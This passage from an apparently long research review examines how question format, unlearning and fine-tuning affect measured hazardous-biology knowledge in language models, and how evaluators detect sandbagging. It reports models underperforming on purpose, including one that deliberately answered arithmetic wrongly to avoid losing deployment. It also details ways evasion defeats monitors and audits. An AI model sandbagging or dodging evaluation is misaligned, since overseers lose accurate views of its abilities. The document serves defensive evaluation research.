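| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | Near 25 |
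| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | Near 25 |

Filtering appears to have removed nearly all of the knowledge when measured by the cloze scores, but about half when measured by the letter scores on the less guessable questions. On those questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored about 9 or 10 points above it.

Either format could be misleading. A model given the answer options can use general biology to rule some of them out, or pick up on clues that the three larger models missed, so it may score above chance without having learned the hazardous fact. In the cloze format, a model with partial knowledge might give the right answer a low probability even if it could pick that answer from a list. A cloze score near chance therefore doesn't prove that the model has no relevant knowledge.

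O'Brien and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that filtering had removed so many exam-style documents that the models could no longer answer with letters. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both models improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap stayed about the same.

Another experiment showed how a score might rise without any gain in true knowledge. The researchers added documents full of false biology to the training data, expecting the models to do worse, but the filtered models' scores often went up. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

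Six other open models also scored much lower in the cloze format. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, got 72.4% on all the lettered questions, 64.6% on the less guessable ones and 46.3% in the cloze format. An evaluator who used only cloze scores, expecting models to show the most ability when given text to continue, would have gotten the lowest estimate for every model. The ranking also changed, with Tulu 3 8B scoring 3 points below Llama on the less guessable lettered questions but more than 3 points above it in the cloze format.

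In this test, the instruction-trained versions of OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 4B each scored about 2 points higher on cloze questions than their base versions, unlike the post-trained models in the grammar tests. The letter and cloze scores come from overlapping but different sets of questions, so the differences between them only approximate the effect of format.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

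Most attempts to remove dangerous knowledge use unlearning, in which developers train a model after pretraining so that it no longer shows the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject.

Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did when the models answered with letters, but filtering lowered them slightly more in the cloze format. An evaluator who used only lettered questions would have misjudged which model showed less of the knowledge in the cloze format.

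Changes to the prompt also brought back some answers, and a low score with one kind of prompt did not guarantee a low score with another. When the researchers used an automated search for text that would make the models answer correctly, the filtered models resisted better on average than those with circuit breaking. The models with circuit breaking did better when the prompt included 16 questions with correct answers.

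Further training had a much larger effect. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after the models were fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles. These articles taught the models nothing about bioweapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models did not improve at all with this training, and they improved relatively little even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which unlearning and similar methods failed after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

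These results support the view that post-training can hide knowledge without removing it, but they don't show that using a base model or giving a model a document to continue is the best way to find that knowledge. Changing the model's weights recovered the most knowledge. Evaluators checking whether unlearning has worked should therefore fine-tune the model as well as vary the format.

The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt. A test without documents or search can therefore underestimate what a model could do with them. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model.

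### Who could use a hidden ability?

How much a format gap matters depends on what an attacker can do with the model. Someone who can only use a chat service usually can't see the model's probabilities. A model that only gives the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones is of little use to someone who doesn't already have the four answers. The best test for this threat is whether the model will write something correct and useful.

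Chat users can still choose their own wording. They can paste in half a document and ask the model to finish it. They can also have the model repeat earlier text before it continues, which greatly improved GPT-4o's chess. An evaluator who tries only plain questions could therefore miss an ability that a patient user would find. Some companies also let customers fine-tune their models. Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers easily got around the checks on such services, so testing these models only through chat would be too narrow.

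An attacker who has a model's weights, whether they were released openly or stolen from a company, can use any format, read the probabilities and train the model further. The relevant measure is then how well the model could do after a determined effort, and the score in any single format is only a lower limit on that. The main obstacle may be finding good training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 to make its questions and datasets, and data on truly dangerous subjects could be harder to obtain.

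Format probably matters most when researchers use small models to forecast what larger ones will be able to do, because harder formats hid more of the smaller models' ability in Hu and Frank's study. Suppose (with invented numbers) that three models of increasing size score 25%, 25% and 45% on hazardous questions when they answer with letters, and 29%, 35% and 41% in the cloze format. A forecaster who had tested only the two smaller models with letters would expect the third to do no better than guessing, but could have seen from the cloze format that scores were already rising with size.

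Another limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that abilities might change suddenly with scale. Some sudden changes may come only from the format of the test. Cloze scores help distinguish these from real changes in ability, if the questions work without a list of options. But cloze scores also have their own floor, as the filtered models' results showed.

### Long tasks, and the missing experiment

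The wording of a question probably matters much less in the long tasks that now dominate tests of leading models. To evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on difficult multi-step tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In such a task, the opening instruction soon becomes a small part of the text the model reads. The rest is the model's own notes, its code and the results of its commands, which give it many chances to correct the mistake if it misinterprets the instruction at first.

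Long tasks have their own task demands, however. In METR's 2024 study, two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one when all three used the same GPT-4 model. In Kolasani and colleagues' chess test, models without reasoning lost most of their games because they failed to follow the required commands. Evaluators of long tasks should therefore worry less about whether the prompt resembles pretraining text and more about the tools, the time allowed and how the model must issue its actions.

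No developer appears to have published a direct test of this concern on a leading model. Such a test would give the base, helpful-only and released versions of one model the same hazardous questions as text to continue, as plain questions and as lettered choices, with and without worked examples. It would also let the post-trained versions reason before answering. For now, the case for a hidden danger rests on evidence from grammar, chess and quizzes, mostly with older or smaller models, and on a biology test in which the cloze format gave the lower scores.

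Outsiders would need unusual access to run the experiment. Such access is possible, since Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the November review. The detailed results might be too sensitive to publish, but a company could report how much scores differed between formats without revealing the questions.

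## Can comparing formats detect deliberate underperformance?

A model may also score badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, either because a developer built this behavior into it or because the model itself has some reason to score low. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a developer who builds in sandbagging to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from testers. A model that does badly when asked a question but well when given text to continue may be sandbagging, but models that aren't sandbagging often show the same pattern.

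### What each cause predicts

A model can score badly because it lacks the ability, because the format gets in the way, or because it is holding back. Each cause predicts something different:

| Cause | Scores across formats | After training on a few correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | Near chance in every format that gives no clues to the answer | Usually little improvement |
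| The format gets in the way | Low in some formats, higher in others | Often a large improvement |
| The model holds back | Low in every format, or only in some; occasionally below chance | Often a large improvement |

Comparing formats is a good way to show that a model has an ability, since one high score in a fair format is enough. But it does not reliably distinguish an awkward format from deliberate underperformance, because both can produce a gap between scores. A model that deliberately underperforms in every format produces no gap and looks as if it lacks the ability.

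Models can also give inconsistent answers because their knowledge is shaky, without deliberately underperforming. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put irrelevant sentences before questions, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic question about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Models tended to change their answers more on questions they got wrong. In simple arithmetic, a correct answer was more stable than a wrong one about 92% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship between stability and correctness. For statistics questions, the figure was only 60%.

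A score well below chance is stronger evidence of deliberate underperformance. Neuropsychologists use this principle to check whether patients are exaggerating their problems. On a test with fixed options, someone who knows nothing will do about as well as guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 12 or fewer correct answers only about once in a thousand attempts.

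*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform, but their scores did not fall below chance. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), explains that Llama 3 8B had mostly chosen answers by their position in the list, and examines whether shuffling the options can expose this. Honest models that are bad at matching letters to answers also favour certain letters, as GPT-3 did, so the habit is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. An honest model can even score below chance if the evaluator counts replies in the wrong format as wrong answers.

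### Why a large gap is weak evidence

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 5% of models sandbag, and that 80% of those models show a large format gap, compared with 40% of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 sandbag, and 40 of them show the gap. So do 380 of the 950 honest ones. The probability that a model with a large gap is sandbagging is then:

P(sandbagging | large gap) = 40 / (40 + 380) ≈ 9.5%

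A large gap between formats nearly doubles the probability that a model is deliberately underperforming, but more than nine in ten models with such a gap are honest. If a model has no large gap, the probability falls only to 10 / (10 + 570), or 1.7%.

The test improves if the evaluator knows what gap is normal for the task and for models of that size. The evaluator can then calculate how unusual a gap is:

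z = (observed gap − average gap of honest models) / standard deviation of their gaps

If honest models of similar size have an average gap of 8 points on this task, with a standard deviation of 5 and a normal distribution, only about 5% of them exceed 16 points. If 60% of sandbagging models still do, and 50 of every 1,000 models are sandbagging, then we would expect 30 sandbagging models and 47.5 honest ones per 1,000 to exceed 16 points. A gap that large therefore raises the probability of sandbagging from 5% to 30 / (30 + 47.5), or about 39%.

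The comparison models have to be similar because the normal gap between formats tends to shrink with model size, varies between languages and sometimes reverses. Some models that aren't deliberately underperforming will still have an unusual gap, as one Qwen 3 model presumably did in the multilingual grammar test.

A model's own earlier results are a better baseline. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used two checks on models told to underperform. The first flagged answer patterns that fit badly with the difficulty of the questions. With the false-positive rate set at 10%, it caught at least 80% of runs with selective underperformance but only 35% of those with uniform underperformance. The second compared the model's ability on 40 questions with an earlier estimate for the same model, and caught 84% of the uniform cases. Together the checks caught 94% to 97% of all runs. This works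 well for a model that has changed since an earlier, honest test, but an evaluator testing a new model has no such baseline.

### Abilities locked behind a password

To find out which methods reveal a hidden ability, researchers need models that are known to have one. Greenblatt and colleagues created them by training models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers can use the password to check what such a model can do, then try to recover the ability without it. These password-locked models are only a stand-in for sandbagging, because their training makes them underperform whether or not they have a motive.

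The researchers locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, finding errors in code, and MMLU questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, where the answer is one letter, this took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

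When the researchers had no correct answers to train the model on, they could still reward its own good attempts. This worked for programming but less well for mathematics, where the locked model produced few correct solutions to reward because it was imitating a very weak model.

In one variation, the format itself was the password. The model solved mathematics problems well in English with standard notation, but imitated the weak model when the problems were in Spanish with a plain-text notation. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it. An evaluator comparing the two formats would have found a large gap, but a model that was bad at mathematics in Spanish could have shown the same gap. The quick recovery would not have distinguished the two cases either, because a few examples also help models that are not deliberately underperforming with an unfamiliar format.

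Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for real sandbagging, where the hidden ability may be harder to recover. They needed two to four times as many examples to unlock small models locked from the start of training as to unlock those locked afterwards. They also made no special effort to block clever prompts from unlocking the models, so their models are a poor test of how well prompting recovers hidden ability.

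### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models and from models made more resistant with circuit breaking, the unlearning method in O'Brien and colleagues' biology study. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Adjusting the models' internal activity failed. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

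Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on four of the same models, all from the Mistral family. The table gives the accuracy each method reached without the password (in per cent):

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
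|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

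Of these methods, writing the start of the reply and having the model continue it is the most similar to giving the model a document to continue. It did very well on three of the four models, and on the circuit-broken base model it scored 34 points higher than worked examples. On the other circuit-broken model, it did worse than every other method except noise. Changing the format can therefore recover a hidden ability, but an evaluator can't rely on any particular format to do so.

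Fine-tuning worked surprisingly poorly on the locked models, given its success in the earlier studies. This may be because Niyigaba and colleagues used only a small number of correct answers, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied widely between training runs. As in Chapman's chess experiment, a failed attempt at fine-tuning does not prove that an ability is absent.

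In a separate test, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform. Adding five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73% but lowered the score of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who relied on worked examples would have detected the underperformance in Qwen3-32B but missed it in the Mistral model.

Le and colleagues trained eleven models of their own, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to underperform without a password. Even when multiple-choice questions were scored by the probabilities of the answer letters, the models were near chance without the password. Reading a model's probabilities instead of its written answers therefore doesn't necessarily get around underperformance built in by training.

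They did recover between 94% and 101% of the missing performance by changing the models' internal activity. They measured how that activity differed between honest and underperforming answers, then adjusted it along that difference to match its value in honest answers. The same method recovered 94% and 99% on two of Hofstätter and colleagues' locked models and 44% on a third, which weakens the earlier conclusion that such methods fail. It did not work on circuit-broken models. It also requires a few examples of the model answering honestly, and an evaluator who had those would already know much of what the test is meant to find out.

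### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights should make it worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that if a model is sandbagging, the changes might disrupt the sandbagging before they damage the ability. They added noise in 100 increasing amounts, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated:

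improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and test in which the model was told to underperform, and noise raised the score in all of them. On hazardous-knowledge questions, Mistral 7B had a ratio of 2.48 when told to underperform and 1.05 when told to do its best. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. The researchers checked that prompt length did not explain the effect, but they didn't compare question formats.

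The most realistic case was Mistral Large, which received no instruction to underperform. While looking through files, it found a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then solved only 67% of 30 simple problems, and in one wrong answer it wrote that it would answer incorrectly to stay below the limit. Two copies of the model altered with noise solved all 30 and no longer mentioned the note. In this case, the written reasoning was clearer evidence of intent than any score.

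A simple classifier that used only the improvement ratio separated sandbagging from honest runs with 96% accuracy. If it were 96% accurate on both sandbagging and honest models, and 5% of all models were sandbagging, only about 56% of the models it flagged would be sandbagging. The ratios also overlap between tests. Llama 3 8B reached 1.14 on arithmetic when it was honest and only 1.18 on hazardous knowledge when it was sandbagging.

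Noise did worse in later tests, failing on all eleven of Le and colleagues' locked models and on the four in the table above. The method seems to work best when an instruction in the prompt causes the underperformance. In that case, the noise may simply make the model ignore the instruction.

### The auditing games

All these researchers knew which models were underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes an experiment by the British AI Security Institute and its partners in which the investigators did not know. One team prepared five models, and another had to find out which were sandbagging. Two were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak did so only on a hacking test. The other three were honest, though the first team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

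In the first phase, the investigators had 160 working hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They rated all three honest models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase, they could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

Much of the failure came from varying the prompt. The investigators tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Cedar improved less than some of the honest models. Honest models also differed in which prompts they responded to, so comparing a suspect with one trusted model was misleading. This is direct evidence that score changes between prompts are hard to interpret without knowing how much they vary among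 honest models.

The investigators also expected too much of one honest model, Yew. It was a copy of the small trusted model, padded with layers that did nothing. They thought it was a larger model and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

Training on a single correct answer from the test was the most useful method. It exposed Cedar during the game and, in a later analysis, raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points. But Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so the gain from training was larger than the drop in score Oak had been hiding. The same training also raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Training on a different task helped reveal Cedar but not Oak, whose underperformance was more selective.

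Oak is the closest of these cases to a format gap, because its password was a small detail in the layout of the information about its tools. The investigators did not happen to test that detail. If they had, they would have seen a 13-point gap, but an honest model struggling with an unfamiliar set-up could have produced the same gap.

After the game, the researchers also investigated noise. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where the models did well, a difference too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. Probes for deception were better at detecting Cedar's underperformance, but the double negatives also triggered them on honest answers.

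Asking the models directly is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging to Llama 3.3 70B, which is not known to have been trained to sandbag. Three of its answers falsely indicated sandbagging, as did six from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on training models on the task to remove possible sandbagging, since this also fixes honest underperformance and works without knowing the cause. Their evidence comes from one team of investigators and ten models, including those in an easier practice game. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same Llama model. They made up 40% of the models in that game, a far higher share than one would expect in practice, where false alarms would be a bigger problem. With the invented gap rates above, a model with a large gap would have a 57% chance of sandbagging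 in that game, compared with 9.5% in the original example.

### Does a document look less like a test?

A model can only adjust its behaviour to a test if something suggests that it is being tested. Some people therefore hope that a model will perform more honestly when given text to continue, which looks less like an exam. This works only if the model is less likely to recognise such text as a test, and if that changes how well it does.

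In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. When she rewrote chat requests in the layout of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, but it classified none of the conversational test items as tests. This is some evidence that such probes detect the layout of a benchmark rather than the purpose of a question.

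A second probe, trained on all four combinations of layout and purpose, wrongly classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests and correctly classified all the conversational test items. But those items all came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. The experiment didn't measure whether the model performed differently in either layout.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. Of these, 24 did better than chance. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Its figure fell to 62% when a conversation's layout no longer indicated its purpose. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and today's leading models probably recognise tests more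 often.

Rewording had no consistent effect in that study. Even neutral paraphrases made 13 of 36 models significantly worse at recognising whether they were under supervision, while others improved. So we can't assume that a document will look less like a test to every model. An unfinished news article might look less like one, but an unfinished exam paper would not, and an isolated sentence in a chat could look stranger than a plain question.

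Signs that a model is being tested can also change its behaviour without any sandbagging. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess their reply, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18% to 13%. An evaluator who told models the same thing in a test of hazardous knowledge might get a lower score only because the models refused more often.

The type of answer may also matter. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts making models more alert to being tested lowered their scores on language tasks. On programming tasks, models sometimes wrote that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code. Models can still underperform on programming, though, since Cedar did so and Greenblatt and colleagues successfully locked programming ability.

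Evaluators can test for a motive more directly by keeping the task the same and changing the consequences of a high score. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives models data-analysis questions and tells them that models that do too well will have some of their abilities removed. It aims to show that a model would deliberately underperform if it had a reason to, which avoids having to judge a single low score against an unknown true ability.

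This idea could be combined with a comparison of formats. In this invented example, the consequences change the gap as well as the scores (accuracies in per cent, gaps in percentage points):

| What the model reads | Question | Text to continue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about consequences | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| A high score will lead to restrictions | 30 | 58 | 28 |

An awkward format alone should produce about the same gap in both rows. The additional 18 points would be a reason to suspect the model was holding back when questioned. Because any extra text can distract a model, the evaluator should also try a note with the opposite message, as Tice and colleagues did when they told Mistral Large that a *low* score would prevent its deployment. The comparison would still miss a model that held back in all four conditions. Fine-tuning on correct answers would be more likely to expose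 such a model.

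## How should evaluators choose and report formats?

Public bodies have published plenty of advice on running and recording tests of language models. Most of it encourages evaluators to look for a model's best performance, but little of it covers which formats to try.

### What official guidance covers

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some of the most detailed advice. NAAIMES, an international network whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, wrote it for independent evaluators who run existing tests. The document warns that "a prompt that doesn't work well on a given model tells you little" about what the model could do with a better one. It also suggests adjusting the formatting to suit the model, and notes that models trained on a test's format may score higher than they would on unfamiliar material.

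NAAIMES's advice on elicitation does not mention base models, fine-tuning or scoring answers by the probability the model assigns them. An evaluator could follow all of it and still test a model only with lettered multiple-choice questions in a chat.

The NAAIMES network drew heavily on draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March, and the network was still relying on the draft in July. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft for comment until 22 February ("SI" stands for super intelligence). Uplift is how much a model improves people's performance at a task, compared with something like an internet search. If the people in an uplift study write their own prompts,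 the evaluator doesn't have to choose a format, but the result depends on how well they prompt.

The British AI Security Institute's checklist for its own elicitation experiments calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and a thorough search for prompting techniques that improve performance. Researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat them. METR's *autonomy evals guide* includes advice on approximating an AI agent's full ability, which is more relevant to long tasks than to short questions. METR labelled the guide version 0.1 and called its protocol an early working draft.

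The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to NAAIMES. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself and does not come from flaws in the method, and externally valid if it holds outside the test. None of these requirements is specifically about format, but a score that drops sharply when the evaluator adds letters to the answer options may be a poor guide to how the model performs in real use. An earlier draft of the code, which Bowen and colleagues quote, would also have had developers compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

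Developers' own reports have sometimes left out much more basic information. Bowen and colleagues surveyed these reports in early 2025 and found that Meta had published only one sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, reporting that the model gave malicious actors no meaningful help. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested a version with safeguards, let alone which formats it had used.

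### One fixed format or the best of many?

A fixed format gives every model the same text. It takes few resources to run, makes results from different months easy to compare, and prevents a developer from picking a flattering prompt. But it can favour some models over others. In O'Brien and colleagues' biology test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Tulu 3 8B with lettered questions but lower in the cloze format.

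Testing each model in its best format gives a score closer to the limit of what the model can do, but the score also depends on how hard the evaluator searched for that format. A company that tries a hundred prompts on its own model and one on a rival's will make its own model look better than it is. NAAIMES recommends always scoring outputs the same way, but letting prompts and settings vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do.

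A good compromise is to test every model in every format on a fixed list and publish all the scores. Readers can then compare two models by their scores in the same format, or look at each model's highest score if they are worried about a dangerous ability. The OLMES rule of running two formats and reporting the better score is a small version of this.

A fixed list can still miss the best prompt, so evaluators may also want to search for better ones, by hand or with another model's help. Each model should then get the same number of attempts to keep the comparison fair. The search should also match what likely attackers could do. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so a prompt that takes an expert a week to find matters less if the likely attackers are amateurs.

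### The highest score is partly luck

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% in each of ten formats, meaning that it would get half of all possible questions right. An evaluator tests each format on 200 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true accuracy by chance, is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Some formats will score above 50% by luck and others below it. If the errors are independent, the highest of k scores will average about:

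p + c × SE

Here c is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten formats c is 1.54, so the best score will average about 55.4%, although no format is better than any other. The problem grows with the number of formats and shrinks with the number of questions:

| Formats tried | c | Average best score, 200 questions | Average best score, 1,000 questions |
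|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 54.1% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 58.0% | 53.6% |

Choosing the best score from several formats also inflates the result of a model that answers at random. On 200 questions with four options, its best score in ten independent formats would average 29.7%, compared with 25% in a single format, and an evaluator might mistake the difference for a little knowledge.

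Real formats are not independent, because evaluators normally use the same questions in all of them. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, all ten scores will be low together, and the best will stand out less from the rest. When the correlation between any two formats is r, the average excess becomes:

c × SE × √(1 − r)

If a model with 50% accuracy gets the same result on 87.5% of the questions in any two formats, the correlation r is 0.75 and the excess falls by half, from 5.4 points to 2.7. A model that guesses afresh each time has a correlation near zero, so the excess is greatest when an evaluator is checking whether a model knows anything at all. That is also when avoiding it matters most.

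The usual remedy is to choose the format using one half of the questions and score it on the other half. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so in the example above the chosen format will average 50% there. According to NAAIMES, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is using the same questions to adjust a test and to report its result.

Splitting 200 questions into two halves raises the standard error of the score on the second half from 3.5 points to 5, and makes the evaluator more likely to choose the wrong format. Suppose one format has a true accuracy of 60% and the other nine have 50%. If errors are independent, the evaluator would pick the best format about 87% of the time using 200 questions, but only about 67% using 100. The score on the second half would then average about 56.7%, more than three points below the model's accuracy in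 its best format.

For a safety test, that is the more dangerous way to be wrong. An evaluator should therefore publish the score on the second half along with every format's score on all the questions. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results also helps, because every question then counts towards the final score. If the two halves favour different formats, the average measures how well the selection method works, not how well the model does in any one format.

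As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust the test and the rest for the final score, but it notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. This split suits a long search for a good prompt on a large test. With only 200 questions, though, the final score might use just 50 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of about ±14 percentage points. For a short, fixed list of formats, an even split makes more sense.

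Another option is to fit a single statistical model to all the answers, such as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability + format effect − question difficulty

If the statistical model treats the format effects as draws from a common distribution, it pulls extreme estimates towards the average, most strongly when there are few data. This removes much of the luck without setting any questions aside. NIST has demonstrated statistical models of this general kind on results from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and reports that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. An evaluator would have to add a term for format to these statistical models.

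All these corrections depend on knowing how many formats the evaluator tried. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering evaluations in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. An evaluator who had registered ten formats could not try fifty and report the best without disclosing the change.

### A protocol for one test of hazardous knowledge

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model knows specialist biology that could help someone make a weapon. The evaluator first writes down the ability to be tested, such as "answers specialist questions about dangerous pathogens correctly, without looking anything up". The definition leaves out planning, laboratory skill and the use of search, which need their own tests. The evaluator also decides in advance which result would call for stronger safeguards.

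In this example the evaluator has 868 questions with four options each, as many as O'Brien and colleagues kept after removing the ones that were easy to guess, and divides them at random into two halves of 434. The formats range from ordinary text to a conversation, shown here with a harmless fact:

| Format | Example | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Document to continue | A textbook paragraph that breaks off at "Most of Earth's core consists of" | Which of four endings is most probable |
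| Cloze | What makes up most of Earth's core? Answer: | Which of four answers is most probable |
| Lettered choice | The same question with four lettered materials | Which letter is most probable |
| Plain question | The same question without the options | Whether the written answer is correct |
| Plain question with reasoning | The same question, with time to reason first | Whether the final answer is correct |

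The document format is the direct measurement, and it takes the most preparation because all four endings have to fit the sentence. Some questions make no sense without their options, and the evaluator should leave these out of every format when calculating a format gap. Otherwise the gap will partly reflect the different questions used in each format.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice questions are easy to score automatically but give a less complete picture than written answers. If another language model marks the written answers, experts should check a sample of its marks.

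The evaluator runs each format both with no examples and with five, which makes ten conditions. The examples should be harmless biology questions, so that they show the model what kind of answer to give without supplying hazardous facts. The choice of examples can also affect the score, so Lee and colleagues drew their examples at random five times and averaged the results.

Raw scores from these formats are not directly comparable, because a model that guesses will get about 25% with four options and almost nothing when it has to write the answer. A simple correction is:

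adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 43% on four-option questions into 24%, the same as a score of 24% on written answers, where a random guess is almost never right. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, so it overstates the knowledge of a model that can rule out one or two options.

The evaluator then tests the base, helpful-only and released versions. The base version gets the plain question as text, followed by "Answer:", and is not tested in the reasoning format. The evaluator should check that the helpful-only version doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had described as having no guardrails in its cybersecurity tests still refused persistently. The evaluator should report refusals and replies in the wrong form in separate columns, because neither is a wrong answer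 about biology.

Next, the evaluator lightly fine-tunes two copies of the helpful-only model, one on ordinary biology passages and the other on ordinary biology questions with written answers, and runs both through all ten conditions. Neither training set contains hazardous material, so a large improvement would suggest that the model already had the knowledge, though it might also just have become better at taking tests. To find out, the evaluator can give the same training to a model known to lack the knowledge, such as one whose developers filtered its pretraining data, and measure how much its score rises.

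Here are some invented results. The evaluator chose each model's best condition on the first half of the questions and then scored it on the second half. All the winning conditions happened to use four options and worked examples, so the table gives raw accuracy:

| Version | Best condition | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Cloze | 41% | 38% |
| Helpful-only | Lettered choice | 47% | 44% |
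| Helpful-only, trained on passages | Lettered choice | 48% | 44% |
| Helpful-only, trained on questions | Lettered choice | 52% | 50% |
| Released | Lettered choice | 30% | 29% |

Suppose the company had decided to strengthen its safeguards if accuracy reached 45%. The released version looks safe, but it refused many of the questions. The helpful-only version scored just below the limit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 49%, so its true accuracy could be above 45%. The copy trained on questions did best on the first half and scored 50% on the second, with an interval that starts just above the limit. The company should therefore strengthen its safeguards, which it would not have known from testing the released version alone.

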